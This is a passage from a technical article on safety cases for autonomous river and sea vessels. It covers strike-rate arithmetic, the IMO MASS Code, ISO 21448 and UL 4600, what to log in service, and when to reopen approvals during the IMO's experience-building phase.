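| Tests | The trial conditions resemble the river | Detection distances in service close to those in the trial | A growing gap between the two |

The parts of the argument depend on each other. If a trunk lies in the boat's path once in 20,000 hours, and the boat detects 95 percent of them and responds safely to 98 percent of those, it avoids 93.1 percent. It will then hit one about every 290,000 hours, which is well within the claim. But if a flood brings a hundred times as many trunks, the interval falls to 2,900 hours. Spending 1 percent of its time in such floods would double the boat's overall strike rate. The argument therefore depends as much on the limit that keeps the boat in port as on the sonar, and an assessor should examine the gauge feed as carefully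 as the sonar.

Multiplying 95 by 98 percent also assumes that the two failures are independent. A fast current may both delay the sonar's detection of a tree trunk and make it harder for the boat to stop. The safety case has to state where such shared causes exist, or its combined figure will be too optimistic.

### What the MASS Code and two other standards ask for

Chapter 6 of the IMO's MASS Code divides approval into five steps, which may overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing and simulation, final approval, and operation. The chapter gives no accident rate for the conventional ship used as the benchmark, so the applicant and the authority have to agree on criteria and a plan for assessing them. The level of detail should match the ship's complexity, novelty and risk.

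This process includes all the parts of a safety case, but they are spread over several documents. Each test report should link its results to the design documents and the test plan. Before final approval, the applicant submits a summary of why the ship is as safe as a conventional one and states that it has met the agreed basis for approval. According to Kasimatis, DNV uses its own assurance frameworks to turn the Code's general expectations into assurance cases for particular projects.

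Chapter 9 is brief about the qualities that matter most for rare hazards. It calls for systems to be robust and "able to operate effectively under adverse conditions", but doesn't list those conditions or give a measure of effectiveness. Testing should start with detailed simulation, then move to components, their integration and finally the whole system. Remote operators should take part in realistic scenarios before certification. Logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions. The separate chapter on software adds that reliability and robustness testing should continue throughout the software's life.

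An assessor still needs a way to treat hazards that nobody has identified. Two standards from outside shipping address this more directly. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers harm from systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. The vessel that ran onto the moved bar with every instrument working is a maritime equivalent. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios through design changes and tests. For the unknown hazardous scenarios, they have to search for new cases, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the vehicles in use.

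UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 and aimed mainly at self-driving cars, requires developers to make a safety case and keep checking it once the vehicle is in use. Developers define *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt even if no accident has happened. The standard doesn't set an acceptable accident rate or a required number of test miles.

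ISO 21448 helps designers search for unknown hazards before approval, and UL 4600 helps them notice afterwards that the search missed something. Neither standard makes it possible to count unknown hazards. A designer working under the MASS Code could use both without conflict, since the Code leaves open the choice of suitable risk-assessment methods.

### What to record in service

Accidents are too rare to be the only indicator of whether a safety case still holds. Suppose the safety case assumes one tree trunk in the boat's path every 20,000 hours, and the boat meets two in its first 1,000 hours, avoiding both. If the assumption were right, two or more encounters would happen in only about one in 800 such periods. The operator therefore has good reason to reject the assumption, even though the boat has had no accidents.

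For calculations like this, the log needs at least the following:

- Hours under way, divided by software version, reach, river stage, light and age of the survey
- Near misses, by a definition fixed in advance, such as a measured clearance below 0.5 metres or a confirmed alarm inside the stopping distance
- Depth residuals, including small ones and those that the navigation filter rejected
- Every entry into a fallback state, with its cause, how long it took and how it ended
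- Every takeover by a person, and what the software was about to do

Operators tend to keep the second and fourth items and neglect the first. Twelve near misses in a month may be alarming if the fleet ran 500 hours, or reassuring if it ran 50,000.

The fallback record also needs attention because the adopted Code no longer mentions it in the navigation chapter. A bracketed clause in an earlier draft would have had the ship automatically record each period in a degraded state and each fallback response, with the time. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), submitted in February 2026 by Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, proposed deleting the clause on the grounds that other provisions, including the general one on data logging, already covered it. That is probably true of a well-designed log. But a supplier who reads only the general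 provision could store the raw data without marking the fallback entries, and someone would have to search months of recordings to count them.

### From soundings to charts and limits

Other vessels can use a sounding once the software has corrected it for water level and the sounder's depth below the surface, and has attached a time, a position and an error estimate. The operator can share it within the fleet at once and send it to the hydrographic office, which will usually take longer to decide whether to change the chart. The International Hydrographic Organization publishes guidance for ships that contribute soundings.

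A fleet should need less evidence to mark a spot as shallower than to mark it as deeper, because an unnecessary detour is less serious than running aground. If the chart shows 4.0 metres and a vessel measures 3.1, with an error of up to 0.4, the rest of the fleet can subtract the error and treat that spot as 2.7 metres deep until someone resurveys it. If the vessel instead measures 5.0 metres, the fleet should keep using 4.0. One track of deep soundings also leaves the water on either side unmeasured, and a fleet that avoids doubtful water will collect most of its soundings where the channel is already good.

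The operator should use incident reports to update the limits in the same way. It can close a reach for a week after a report of a tug hitting a log, and several such reports in a season justify raising the assumed number of trunks and recalculating the strike rate. The operator needs someone responsible for this, because a public warning may never reach the bridge, as happened with the *Clipper Adventurer*.

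Port authorities could use the vessels' data too, but the Code doesn't entitle them to it. The February proposal would have let port and coastal states request logged data, but the adopted text gives access only to the ship's administration and marine investigation authorities. A port that wants soundings from autonomous vessels in its channel will have to make its own agreement with the operator, perhaps as a condition of entry.

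### When to reopen an approval

A riverbed changes too often for an authority to review every shift. Limits such as a maximum survey age deal with expected changes without changing the approval. The authority needs to intervene when a change undermines the argument for the limits.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | Needed before normal service resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Detection trials, strike-free hours | Replay of logged encounters and a new blind trial |
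| New river | Hazard rates, sensor ranges | Local survey, debris estimate and trials there |
| Bed moves faster than assumed | Survey-age limit | A new rate of change and a shorter limit |
| An indicator crosses its threshold | The claim tied to it | An explanation, and a repair or narrower envelope |
| Fallback response fails | The response claim | Repeated tests under the conditions of the failure |
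| Second ship for the same operator | Takeover times | Simulated emergencies involving both ships |

The last row is the IMO's example of a change that may require a review. For the other rows, the Code's support for a review is uneven. The duty to repeat part of the risk assessment applies when the concept of operations changes, and a faster-moving bed might not change that document. The table of approval documents in annex 1 is broader, since it lists the risk assessment among the documents needed during operation "in case of changes in the approved concept, assumptions and conditions". An applicant who writes "the bed rises by no more than 0.3 metres in 40 days" into the approved assumptions gives the authority a clear reason to act when a survey shows a rise of 0.8 metres over that period.

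Software has a similar gap. The Code provides for an additional survey after major modifications, which may include updates affecting the "compatibility, security and stability" of a software system. A retrained detector could meet all three conditions and still miss more logs than its predecessor. The Code's list of major modifications is open-ended, so an authority can include retraining, but it would be wise to say so when it first grants approval. Otherwise the next scheduled check may be the annual survey, when inspectors look at the ship's operating records.

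In the meantime, the operator should act without waiting for the authority. If a fallback response fails, the operator can return the vessel to supervised service or a lower speed the same day. The authority can also attach conditions to the original approval that impose such restrictions automatically, for example by ending unsupervised operation after any unexplained grounding.

### The experience-building phase as of December 2026

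The IMO intends to collect this kind of evidence internationally before it makes the Code mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the mandatory version will draw on the voluntary Code, the results of an experience-building phase and a review by the relevant sub-committees. The experience-building phase was still being planned in early December 2026. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that the Maritime Safety Committee produced a draft framework in May and named six other IMO bodies to support work on the mandatory Code. The committee was due to consider the draft at its mid-December session.

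The phase should have three parts: collecting data, analysing it and revising the Code. In *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, an article for the industry body Shipping Australia, Shahbakhsh (2026) expects these to produce a reporting template and a shared data repository. She worries most that the evidence will come from narrow, promotional trials in highly controlled environments and create false confidence. She wants reports to include near misses, unsafe states, failed transfers of control and procedures that didn't work, and to let operators explain in their own words what went wrong.

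Her list of data for each report includes the type of water, the mode of operation and time spent in it, who was in control, and whether the ship was in a normal, degraded or fallback condition. The time in each mode would give the hours needed to calculate any strike rate. But the list has no entry for survey age, depth residuals, debris or software version. Without them, analysts could count how often ships entered a fallback state in a channel but couldn't tell whether an old chart had contributed.

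Classification societies, which check ships against technical rules, will probably supply much of the material. Their international association, IACS (2026), supports the phase and has promised to contribute lessons learned. It is also drafting recommendations on risk-assessment techniques suited to the complexity of autonomous ships. Kasimatis lists access to data among the open questions, and companies may hesitate to share records of near misses with competitors.

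Even full reporting would provide little statistical evidence about strikes. If twenty ships each logged 5,000 hours a year for two years without a strike, the combined 200,000 hours would give an upper bound on the strike rate of about one in 67,000 hours. Combining the hours would be valid only if the ships, software and waters were similar enough. The IMO would learn more from near misses and residuals, because there would be enough of them to compare between ships. Small river vessels may add little data of either kind unless governments that choose to apply the Code to them ask their operators to file the same reports.
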